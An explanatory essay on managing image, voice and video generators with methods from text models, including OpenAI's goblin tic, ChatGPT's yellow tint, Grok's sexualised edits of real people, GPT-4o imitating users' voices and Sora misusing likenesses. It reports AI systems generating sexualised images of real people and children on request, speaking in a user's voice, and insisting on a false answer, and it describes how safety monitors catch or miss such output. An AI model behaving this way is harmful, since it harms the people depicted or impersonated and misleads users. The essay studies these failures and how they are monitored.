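# Managing image, audio and video generators with methods developed for text generators

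## How the methods work on text, and how other generators differ

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and then produces new items that resemble them. The most familiar ones write text, but others make pictures, voices, songs and film clips. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) lists DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for images, Jukebox and AudioLM for music and speech, and Sora and Veo for video. The companies that run these models keep adjusting them after release because faults appear that nobody had tested for, some dangerous and many only odd.

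Managing text generators has three parts. Monitoring is repeated measurement of what a deployed model produces, to notice faults and changes. Comparison is measuring how outputs differ between two models or two versions of one model. Retraining is any further training that changes a model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour), from fine-tuning on a small set of examples to a whole new training run. Much of the work concerns habits, which are recurring features of the outputs that users did not ask for, such as a favourite word or the yellow cast of many ChatGPT images. It also concerns defaults, which are what a model produces when the prompt leaves something open, such as the colour of a car. Developers use the same methods on harmless habits as on safety failures, and the public record of one harmless habit is unusually complete.

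### A text habit, from complaint to repair

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Users had collected examples, and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted several, including "sensible little goblin" and an explanation that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, the frequency of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, which can look large for rare words, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

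Mentions of the creatures returned in greater numbers with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke the count down by personality, a setting that at the time let users choose ChatGPT's style of speaking. One option, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained nearly eighty times as many goblin mentions as a response in any other style. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across the personalities.

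After the breakdown, the goblins could still have come from either training or the Nerdy personality's system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's messages, which included an instruction to use playful language. To test whether training contributed, OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how each reward had scored attempts at the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward written to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

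That figure counts datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each. It also doesn't prove that the reward responded to the word itself, because answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, saying that the reward favoured a playful style, that some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the tic, and that the tic became more common along with the style.

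Goblins also turned up for people who had never chosen Nerdy. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company took this as evidence of transfer, meaning that training in one condition had changed behaviour in another. It also described a loop that could have made the problem worse. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic in those outputs can enter the next round of training data. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

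OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 then fell. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For that model, OpenAI relied on an instruction in the Codex prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless the user's question plainly calls for them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared in the prompt twice.

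An instruction like this doesn't change the model's weights. For users who wanted the creatures back, OpenAI published a short command that removes every line containing "goblins" from the prompt and then starts Codex. OpenAI gave no count for a model trained entirely after the clean-up, so its account documents the cause of the problem more fully than the effect of the fix.

### What made the goblins easy to find

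Nearly every step above was a search for a string of letters. Counting occurrences of "goblin" requires no judgement, and a program can do it with almost no mistakes. It can search a year of conversations as easily as a day's.

A developer can also search for the same string throughout the system. OpenAI searched for it in ChatGPT's answers, in attempts made during reinforcement learning and in the fine-tuning data, and its command for allowing goblins again searches for it in the prompt. Because the word is identical in all these places, a developer can trace a habit from the complaint back to the examples that taught it and delete them.

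The methods also depend on records. Measuring a rise of 175% requires a figure from before the launch. Nobody was concerned about goblins then, so the count has to be made later from saved conversations. Text takes little space to store, at about two kilobytes for a 300-word answer.

Even in text, some habits can't be measured by counting words. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint about epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure in which a writer makes a statement and immediately replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." No single word identifies the figure, since "not" and "is" occur in many other sentences. To count it, a developer needs a detector, a program or model that decides whether an output shows a given feature, and must then measure the detector's errors. The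 preprint also reports early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others, so an average over all genres could look normal while both faults persisted. Most habits in images, voices and videos are more like epanorthosis than like the goblins example, because they also need a detector.

### Generators that work token by token

A text generator works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every entry on the list. The program picks one entry, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of the single steps:

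p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token and the vertical bar means "given". The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random, often from a shortlist of the most probable ones. Tewari points out that the only randomness is in these draws, which happen after the network has computed its probabilities.

A picture has no words, so this method needs a substitute vocabulary. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how engineers build one. An encoder network compresses the image into a grid with a list of numbers at each position. The program replaces each list with the index of the closest entry in a codebook, and a decoder network turns the grid of indices back into pixels. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder until the rebuilt image is close to the original. The engineers then freeze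 all three and train an autoregressive model to predict the indices one after another, as it would predict words.

ChatGPT has used token-by-token generation for pictures. In an addendum to the system card for GPT-4o (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI (2025) described the image generation it introduced that March as autoregressive, unlike its older DALL·E. The Verge reported that the system fills in an image from left to right and top to bottom. The approach also works for sound, because engineers can cut a recording of a voice or music into short stretches and give each one a code. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as an autoregressive model that accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, and it can answer in speech.

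Counting tokens is no longer useful when they represent images instead of text. OpenAI's API reports the number of image tokens in each output, but that number measures only the size of the job. Each codebook entry represents the look of a small region, and the decoder processes it together with its neighbours. No entry means "goblin", and a tint is spread across the whole grid. Searching has the same problem. A developer could encode the training images with the same codebook and search for matching runs of indices, which might find near-copies, but a goblin seen from another angle would have completely different indices.

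Speech has some of the convenience of text, because speech recognition can transcribe it and a program can then count the words. The transcript omits accent, pace and tone of voice, and instrumental music has no words to transcribe.

One advantage of text carries over fully to autoregressive image models. The product formula holds for codes as it does for words, so a developer can compute exactly how probable a given grid of codes is under both the old and the new weights. Common forms of preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely than the other, start from such probabilities.

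### Diffusion

Many image and video generators work by diffusion: they turn random noise into an image, sound or video by removing noise in many steps. To train such a model, engineers take a real image and spoil it with random noise, to varying degrees. In the version that Tewari sets out, the spoiled image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image and ε is the noise. The number ᾱ_t sets the mixture: it is close to 1 at the early steps, when the image is almost intact, and close to 0 at the end, when almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the spoiled image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that the engineers in fact added.

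Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, usually mixes in a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats. The user's prompt steers the estimate at every step. The classic procedure takes hundreds of steps, though engineers have since found ways to use fewer. Many systems also reduce computation by working on a compressed version of the image and decoding it to pixels at the end. Shirvani traces this development.

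Diffusion gives a developer who is tracing a habit less to work with than token-by-token generation does. The output is a very large set of brightness and colour values, with no units to count, not even meaningless ones. In a text, a developer can find the position where "goblin" appeared, check its probability and see which other words were likely there. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, so there is no comparable position to inspect. The exact probability of an output is usually unavailable too. Tewari notes that training maximises only a lower bound on it, so a method that needs probabilities has to use an approximation.

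Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 240 images, and a generator's habit may not be visible in any one of them. For example, a program can detect a camera that always drifts slowly forward only by comparing frames. Shirvani lists coherence over long stretches, control of motion and much heavier computation among the main difficulties of video generation. The heavier computation also makes it expensive to produce enough samples for a test.

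Keeping records of images, audio and video costs more than keeping records of text, whichever method produced the file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and the company's image models. If each image took up one megabyte, a week's images would take up three petabytes. The same number of 300-word answers would need about six terabytes, roughly one five-hundredth as much. A company can keep a sample instead, but the sample has to be large enough to include examples of behavior nobody has noticed yet, and the company still needs a way to search it.

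Outsiders often do not know which kind of generator they are testing. OpenAI declined to say what sort of model powers ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the successor's training data and safeguards but not its generation method. An outside test therefore has to work from the finished picture alone.

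### When a language model rewrites the prompt

Many products rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI tells programmers that when a chat model uses image generation as a tool, the chat model automatically revises the prompt to get better results. It might change "a car" to "a red sports car on a coastal road at sunset". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the thinking mode of Images 2.0 can also search the web and reason about a basic prompt before it draws.

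This makes it harder to tell where a habit comes from. If the cars keep coming out red, the image generator may default to red, or the chat model may keep writing the word "red". Retraining the wrong model would be expensive and change little. The stage before drawing can greatly affect the images. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts written to provoke images that break its rules. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the images broke them before filtering. In thinking mode the share was 6.7%, which OpenAI attributes to training that mode's model to turn such requests into safe ones.

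Rewriting also helps developers, because the revised prompt is text they can analyse. OpenAI's interface returns it in a separate field, and a developer who stores that field can count "red" exactly as OpenAI counted goblins. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes how to call the image model directly, without the chat model, which allows a further check. If the same prompt produces red cars through the chat model and mixed colours through the direct route, that suggests the chat model is the cause. A tester should still keep any revised prompt that the direct route returns, because the record for that route also has a field for it.

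Voice products can hide a similar chain of models. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral clip in which ChatGPT's voice mode said it ran on GPT-6, then insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. A tester who recorded only the audio would have attributed the error to GPT-6 instead of GPT-Live-1.

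### Seeds and embeddings

Two tools recover some of what is lost when the output is not text. One is the seed, the number that fixes a generator's random choices. A generator that draws at random gives a different picture each time, so a difference between pictures from two versions may be due to chance. With the same seed, prompt, settings and weights, the program starts from the same noise or makes the same draws, so it produces the same output, apart from small differences that hardware can introduce.

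A developer can compare two versions of a model by giving the old and new weights the same prompts and seeds, so that any differences between the paired outputs come from the weights. This works well for diffusion models because both versions start from identical noise, and the early noise strongly influences the layout. Outputs generated token by token diverge sooner, because once the two versions pick different tokens at one position, every later token follows from a different sequence.

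Without seeds, the tester has to rely on large samples. Suppose one version of an image generator makes 40% of cars red when the prompt gives no color, and its successor makes 50% red. With 100 images from each, the standard error of the difference (roughly, its typical size from chance alone) is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 images from each, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the gap is clear. Producing 1,000 short texts costs little, but producing 1,000 videos costs much more.

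Embeddings are a partial substitute for the word search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, sound or text so that similar items lie close together. A separate network, trained for the purpose, computes it. Programs commonly measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. A developer who has found one picture with a stray goblin can compute its embedding and pull up the nearest pictures from last month's outputs. The same query works on the training images, so that a habit can again lead back to the examples that taught it.

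Searching by embedding is less exact than searching for a word. Similarity depends on what the embedding network learned, and a network trained to recognise subjects may place two portraits of the same man close together even if one is much yellower. A query for goblins may also return gnomes and garden statues. The search ranks every item in the archive by its similarity to the query, so someone has to choose a cutoff, and the number of goblins counted depends on that choice.

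## Image, audio and video cases that raise the question

### The yellow cast of ChatGPT images

In late March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into GPT-4o, and users complained about its colours within days. Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow* traces the complaint to 28 March, when someone posted a comic on Reddit about AI art always having a yellow tint. Hardly anyone responded, but a post in another Reddit forum the next day drew about 50 comments. The subject became popular only in May, when someone asked on X why AI images were "getting more and more yellow" and the post collected 274,000 likes in ten days.

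The growing number of complaints doesn't prove that the tint was getting stronger, because more ChatGPT images were in circulation by then and people who had read about the tint knew what to look for. With the goblins, OpenAI could count a word in saved answers, but users comparing pictures on social media had only their impressions. Accounts also differed on which models had the fault. Some early posts blamed DALL-E and Midjourney as well, while TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* called the tint specific to ChatGPT.

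*GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a benchmark study of GPT-4o's images, also noted a warm colour bias and suggested the training data as a cause, but did not test this. The study included GenEval, a standard benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. GPT-4o scored 0.84 out of 1, but GenEval did not reveal the bias, since a red car under a faint yellow tint still passes as a red car.

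Freepik, a company that sells stock images and AI image tools, measured the cast. An invented picture has no correct colours to compare it with, so Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling* describes a test with reference images. The company gave GPT-4o a set of finished pictures and asked it to reproduce them exactly. A digital picture stores separate brightness values for red, green and blue, normally from 0 to 255. For each of these channels, Freepik averaged the values over the whole picture and took the difference:

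shift in channel c = mean of c in the copy − mean of c in the original

All three channels fell a little, which made the copies darker. Blue fell much more than red or green. Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, so a picture that loses blue turns yellow. Freepik found the yellow cast in every copy in its set.

The test rules out the explanation that users were asking for warm scenes. Using averages was also sensible, because GPT-4o shifted and reshaped some objects when it copied a picture. Those changes would spoil a pixel-by-pixel comparison but barely affect a channel's mean. However, Freepik measured copies, and the model may tint invented scenes more or less strongly. The company doesn't say how many pictures it used. It also reports no results for a second generator, which would help to distinguish a fault of GPT-4o from the colour that any generator might lose in copying.

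Freepik then looked for a correction. It first tried adding a constant to each channel, such as 12 to blue and 5 to red, which made some dark images too bright and left others almost unchanged. Multiplying worked better:

corrected value = α_c × value in the copy

Here α_c is a fixed factor for channel c. In a picture's blue channel, for example, adding 12 raises a shadow value of 20 by 60% but a highlight value of 200 by 6%. Multiplying by 1.1 would raise both by 10%, to 22 and 220, and leave black unchanged. Freepik chose the factors by trying a range for each channel and keeping the ones that brought the copies closest to the originals.

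A fixed factor alters the colours of a sunset as well as an unwanted tint. The script that TechRadar reprinted from a Reddit user has a similar weakness. It converts the picture to a format with a separate blue–yellow channel, measures how far the average lies on the yellow side of neutral, and subtracts 80% of that excess from every pixel, so it would take colour out of the flowers in a picture of sunflowers.

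Both corrections edit the finished file and leave the generator unchanged. Asking ChatGPT for a less yellow version makes it redraw the whole picture, often with visible differences, so TechRadar recommended asking for a neutral white balance in the original prompt. Redrawing may also strengthen the tint. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gpt-image-1 Transparency / "Remove background" also cuts out other white spots*, one developer wrote that a further edit made the entire image more yellow. If each edit yellowed the image by removing 5% of its remaining blue, five edits would remove about 23%.

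### Later versions, and the missing explanation

OpenAI replaced the generator in December 2025 with GPT Image 1.5. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company reran many examples from the first launch and lists "how natural outputs look" among the improvements, but it doesn't mention the yellow cast. OpenAI kept the older version available in ChatGPT, so an outsider could have given both versions the same reference pictures and compared the loss of blue.

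There is much less public evidence about GPT Image 1.5. In *GPT-Image-1.5 rolling out in the API and ChatGPT*, another thread on the developer forum, a user compared old and new pictures of crowds and thought that the "dark sepia look might be mitigated". The user based this impression on a handful of pictures and did not measure colour.

Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), OpenAI promised pictures that feel less AI-generated. For Images 2.5, in September, OpenAI promised more natural lighting and richer textures, again without mentioning the yellow cast. These descriptions could refer to removing the cast, but they could also refer to other changes, such as better shadows. The cast has probably weakened since GPT-4o, but no one has measured by how much or in which version.

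Reddit users complained about noise in pictures from Images 2.5. TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’* then tested the model on scenes with areas that should be smooth. A grey studio background behind a mug and the twilight sky behind a barn owl both came out grainy, although the prompts had asked for smooth gradients and no noise. A few pictures judged by eye can't establish how common the grain is or whether Images 2.0 had less of it, but they suggest that it is harder to avoid by prompting than the yellow tint was. The grain may be a side effect of training for richer textures, much as the goblins came with a playful style, but nobody has shown this.

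OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an explanation for the yellow cast. Know Your Meme lists the popular, unproven theories: training photographs taken in the golden light before sunset, old paintings, sepia prints, and the fashion for pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. The Ghibli theory doesn't fit the dates, because users were complaining within days of the launch, too early for the model to have learned the tint from pictures they had made with it.

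Research on other models offers two more candidates. *Boost Your Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examines a generator whose colours shifted after preference optimisation. The researchers compared the mean and spread of each channel in the compressed versions of the preferred and rejected training images. The means differed by a cosine distance of 0.2035 (zero would be no difference in direction), and the spreads by only 0.005. Preference optimisation teaches a model whatever separates the preferred images from the rejected ones, so the researchers inferred that the model had learned the difference in means along with the intended improvement in anatomy. This closely resembles OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, in which the rewarded answers happened to share a word.

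The second candidate is the scoring. *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (2026) changed only the saturation of real photographs and found that existing evaluation models strongly favoured the more saturated versions. A developer who used such a model as a reward would train the generator towards vivid colour. But saturation is the strength of colours, and a vivid picture can be blue as easily as yellow. Neither study examined ChatGPT. Testing these ideas on GPT-4o would require its training images and reward scores. OpenAI had data of this kind when it traced the goblins, but outsiders do not.

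### Grok's edits of real people

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X. From late December 2025, users had it edit photographs of real people into sexualised images, which then spread on X. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* describes targets ranging from young women to football stars. One user then discovered that Grok also produced such images of children.

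That discovery showed that the failure could happen, but not how often. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an estimate based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced on X in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second figure is 0.5% of the total, or roughly 100 images in the sample. Chance would typically move a count of 100 by about 10, so the sample was large enough to establish the order of magnitude. Misjudging people's ages from pictures is another source of error, which a larger sample would not reduce.

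xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", according to The Decoder, and said that it was urgently fixing them. It added that child sexual abuse material is illegal and prohibited. In January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and then announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

The phrase "lapses in safeguards" doesn't specify which check failed. In an image editor, a safety monitor (a model that checks requests or outputs against a policy and can block them) can examine the written request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. A monitor built for text reads only the request. Whether an edit is harmful can depend on who is in the photograph and how old they are, so the same request may be acceptable for one photograph and a crime for another. The developer therefore has to check the images too, and xAI's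 admission doesn't indicate whether the company was doing so.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED found explicit images of prominent women, made without their consent, still on Grok's platform in June 2026. xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered. The finding is clear evidence of poor moderation of stored images but weaker evidence about the generator, because a picture found in June could date from before the January restrictions. To learn whether the restrictions worked, a tester would need to know when Grok made each picture, or send Grok the same requests before and after the change.

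### GPT-4o and the user's voice

People outside the company uncovered the Grok failure after release, but OpenAI found a failure in GPT-4o's speech before most users had access to the feature. During testing in 2024, the model occasionally began to speak in a voice like the user's. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's.

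OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke a system into misbehaving. They spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases from March to June 2024, starting with an internal tool and ending with the ordinary phone app. OpenAI describes the imitation as rare but doesn't publish a rate, so outsiders can't compare this model's rate with a later one's.

It also does not explain why the imitation happened. The model's design suggests a possible reason, though this is a guess. GPT-4o continues a sequence of tokens, and in a spoken conversation that sequence contains the user's voice as well as its own. The model can therefore wrongly continue in the user's voice, just as a text model sometimes writes the user's next message. As with accent and tone, a transcript would not reveal the fault.

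In response, OpenAI trained the model, in the later stages of training, to imitate recordings in its preset voices, which were made with actors. It also built a separate classifier that runs while the model is speaking and compares the output voice with the preset voice the user has chosen. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the output.

Two figures describe such a detector:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

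recall = correct alarms / all real deviations

OpenAI reported that the classifier had a recall of 1.0 in all languages, with a precision of 0.96 for conversations in English and 0.95 for those in other languages. It therefore missed none of the deviations in the test, but about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. A false alarm ends a conversation in which nothing was wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than it needed to.

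The recall figure is impressive, but OpenAI claimed to catch only all "meaningful" deviations, and deciding which ones are meaningful takes some judgement. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the test set, which included other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and recordings of various people. A detector that catches all of 300 examples could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples).

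Precision is harder to carry over to everyday use because it depends on how common the fault is. Suppose half the test conversations contained a deviation. A recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96 would then mean the classifier raised a false alarm in about 4% of normal conversations. If only one real conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, the same classifier would raise more than 400 false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI doesn't report what share of its test conversations contained deviations, so the false-alarm rate may have been far lower. The example shows only that 0.96 can't be read as the share of interrupted users who had heard the wrong voice.

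The classifier cut off the output when the model generated an unintended voice, but it did not make the model less likely to generate one. OpenAI wrote that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model" and relied on the cut-off to make the remaining risk minimal. It reported this result from internal tests and gave no count from use after release.

Voice mode also produced odd sounds that posed no such risk. OpenAI warned in its release notes for a June 2025 update of unexpected changes in tone and pitch, more noticeable in some voices than in others. It also said that voice mode still occasionally, though rarely, produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music, and that it was investigating. A classifier that checks who is speaking wouldn't necessarily detect changes in pitch. Each of these faults needs its own detector, and OpenAI gave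 no rates for any of them.

### Real people in Sora 2

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing its videos. Living people could record themselves and choose who could put them in videos. Historical figures had no such protection, and users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them insulting.

On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced in a joint statement that the company had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its protections for historical figures. OpenAI would also let representatives of other historical figures ask it to exclude their likenesses. Four days later, OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, after Cranston's face and voice had appeared in Sora videos without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had tightened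 the safeguards.

These two similar episodes had different causes. OpenAI's rules allowed the videos of King, so the company had to change the rule. The rules already required consent from someone like Cranston, but enforcement failed. In both cases, OpenAI neither described the technical change nor published failure rates from before and after it.

A developer can add this kind of block in days, without retraining, by refusing requests that contain a name. Users can easily get around it by describing a famous person without naming them. A stronger check searches the finished video's frames and soundtrack for a protected face or voice, which requires reference material for each person. Public statements don't show which of these methods OpenAI used. There was also little time to judge the long-term result, because OpenAI had scrapped Sora to save money by the time it launched Images 2.0,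 according to *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop ‘Renaissance’*, an article on the launch.

### Habits and safety failures

The yellow cast is the case most similar to the goblins. Nobody asked for it, it appeared across unrelated subjects, and a single picture with it did no harm. The grain in Images 2.5 and the wandering pitch in voice mode are similar faults. For such faults, the useful measurement is an average or a rate, and a developer can accept a low value. Unlike the goblins, the yellow cast has no published cause.

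Grok's edits and the Sora videos are very different from the goblins because users asked for them. The models followed instructions that they, or the systems around them, should have refused. Measuring what a model produces by default would not have revealed this fault, which appears only when someone makes such a request. At the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reports for its own models, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 3,000 harmful images a week.

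GPT-4o's voice imitation belongs to both groups. Like a verbal tic, it arose without anyone asking for it, and a developer could look for its source in training in the same way. But a model that speaks in a user's voice could alarm the user or help someone impersonate them, so OpenAI had to check every conversation as it happened rather than wait for a retrained model to make the imitation rarer.

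## Measuring one feature of an image, a voice or a video

OpenAI counted goblins with a text search, but to measure a feature of a picture, a voice or a video, a developer first has to choose a detector. The detector can be a calculation on the raw signal, a trained classifier, a question put to a multimodal model (one that accepts images or sound as well as text), a comparison of embeddings, or a person filling in a form. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on image generators and found all of these in use, with no agreed standard.

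### Calculations on the signal

Some features are simple properties of the file, such as the average colour that Freepik used to measure the yellow cast. A digital sound recording is a long list of numbers that trace the sound wave, and a program can compute its level from them:

level in decibels = 20 × log₁₀ √(mean of x²)

Here x stands for each number in the list. Doubling every number raises the level by about 6 decibels. Perceived loudness also depends on frequency, so a more accurate measure gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best.

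Pitch is the rate at which the wave repeats. A program can find it by sliding a copy of a short stretch along the recording until the two match. If they match after 5 milliseconds, the wave repeats 200 times a second, a pitch of 200 hertz. The wave also matches itself after two repetitions, so a careless program sometimes reports half the true pitch. To study the wandering pitch in ChatGPT's voice mode, a developer could take the average pitch f of each sentence and compare it with the voice's usual pitch f₀:

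shift in semitones = 12 × log₂(f / f₀)

A rise from 200 to 212 hertz is about one semitone. The developer could then count the sentences whose pitch strays by more than a chosen number of semitones.

Such calculations take little computing power and need no training data. The same file always gives the same number, so developers can compare last year's figures with today's. But the number reflects everything that affects the signal, including things the developer did not mean to measure.

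### Skin colour and lighting

The colour of a face in a picture depends on both the skin and the light. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tried to separate the two when studying the people that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 draw by default. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri sent each prompt to each model 400 times, with default settings and no fixed seeds, and kept all 3,200 images.

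To correct for lighting, Balestri's program uses CIELAB, a colour space with one value for lightness and two for colour, in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different. The program evens out the local contrast in lightness and blends the result half and half with the original. It then corrects the white balance by ignoring the face, treating the brightest background pixels as white, and adjusting the colour channels of the whole picture accordingly. Many white-balance methods instead assume that a picture averages out to grey, which fails for a portrait because skin fills much of the frame.

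Next, the program locates the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It sorts the skin pixels into four groups by colour, then averages the largest groups, using as many as it needs to cover at least 36% of the skin. This reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow. Finally, it finds the nearest tone on three standard scales, including the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). DeepFace, an open-source face analysis program, supplied the apparent gender and race.

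DeepFace classified 93.7% of the people Gemini drew as women and 70.6% of those GPT Image 1.5 drew as men. The prompt's wording greatly affected GPT Image 1.5, which drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone". DeepFace classified about 96% of the faces from both models as white. GPT Image 1.5 drew lighter skin than Gemini, with averages on the Monk scale of 3.42 to 3.85, depending on the prompt, compared with 4.16 to 5.14 for Gemini.

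According to Balestri, warm lighting darkens the raw measurements, which hides part of the preference for light skin. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't print raw and corrected values side by side, so the size of the effect is unknown. The correction can also introduce errors. If the brightest part of the background is a cream wall, the program will treat cream as white and shift the skin towards blue.

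The correction doesn't remove another confounder, make-up. Both models often gave women blush and warm make-up on the cheeks, which the program counts as skin, and women's measured skin was darker than men's. Balestri suggests that make-up explains part of this difference. Make-up probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the models, though. Women appeared in less than 1% of GPT Image 1.5's images for "a human being" and in 72.5% of its images for "someone", yet the average skin tone was almost the same (3.50 and 3.42).

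Whether to correct for lighting depends on the feature being measured. A developer measuring the yellow cast should leave out white balancing, because it would remove the cast.

### Classifiers and multimodal models

To detect a feature that no simple formula defines, such as a goblin, a developer can train a classifier on labelled examples or use an existing one. A classifier is fast enough to process millions of files, but it may work poorly on images unlike its training examples. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested image safety classifiers on 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures and found that the classifiers were less effective on the generated ones because of differences in quality, style and layout.

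Classifiers for the same feature also differ in accuracy. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three of them on 1,832 generated faces, taking the correct labels from prompts that specified the gender and race of everyone in the picture. FairFace, a classifier trained on faces, and CLIP, a general model that matches images to descriptions, were both right about gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace was right 93% of the time. Using the prompts as labels avoids labelling by hand, but if the generator ignores a prompt, a classifier that identifies the face correctly is marked wrong.

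A multimodal model can measure a new feature without further training. The developer asks it "Is the car red? Answer yes or no" about each image and counts the answers. This costs more per image than a small classifier, and the answers can change with the wording or when the provider updates the model. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), a multimodal model labelled the attributes of generated objects such as cars and cups. Human checkers found 7.7% of the labels wrong, mostly where the categories were vague, such as "brand text" and "mixed text logo". Bias scores computed with different multimodal models correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 for cars from GPT Image 1, but only 0.77 to 0.82 for cups from Qwen Image. High correlations are some evidence that the scores are reliable, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

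Narrow questions about visible things are safer. Wan and colleagues report that BLIP-2, an older multimodal model, failed to classify gender in complicated pictures, such as those with several people. They also describe a study that detected items such as trousers instead of classifying gender.

### Voices, and features without names

Some features, such as a particular voice, are easier to specify with an example than with a description. To check whether a voice model has kept to its preset voice, a developer can use a speaker-recognition network, which computes an embedding that depends mainly on the speaker and much less on the words. A program then computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the output and a reference recording of the preset voice, and flags the output if the similarity is too low.

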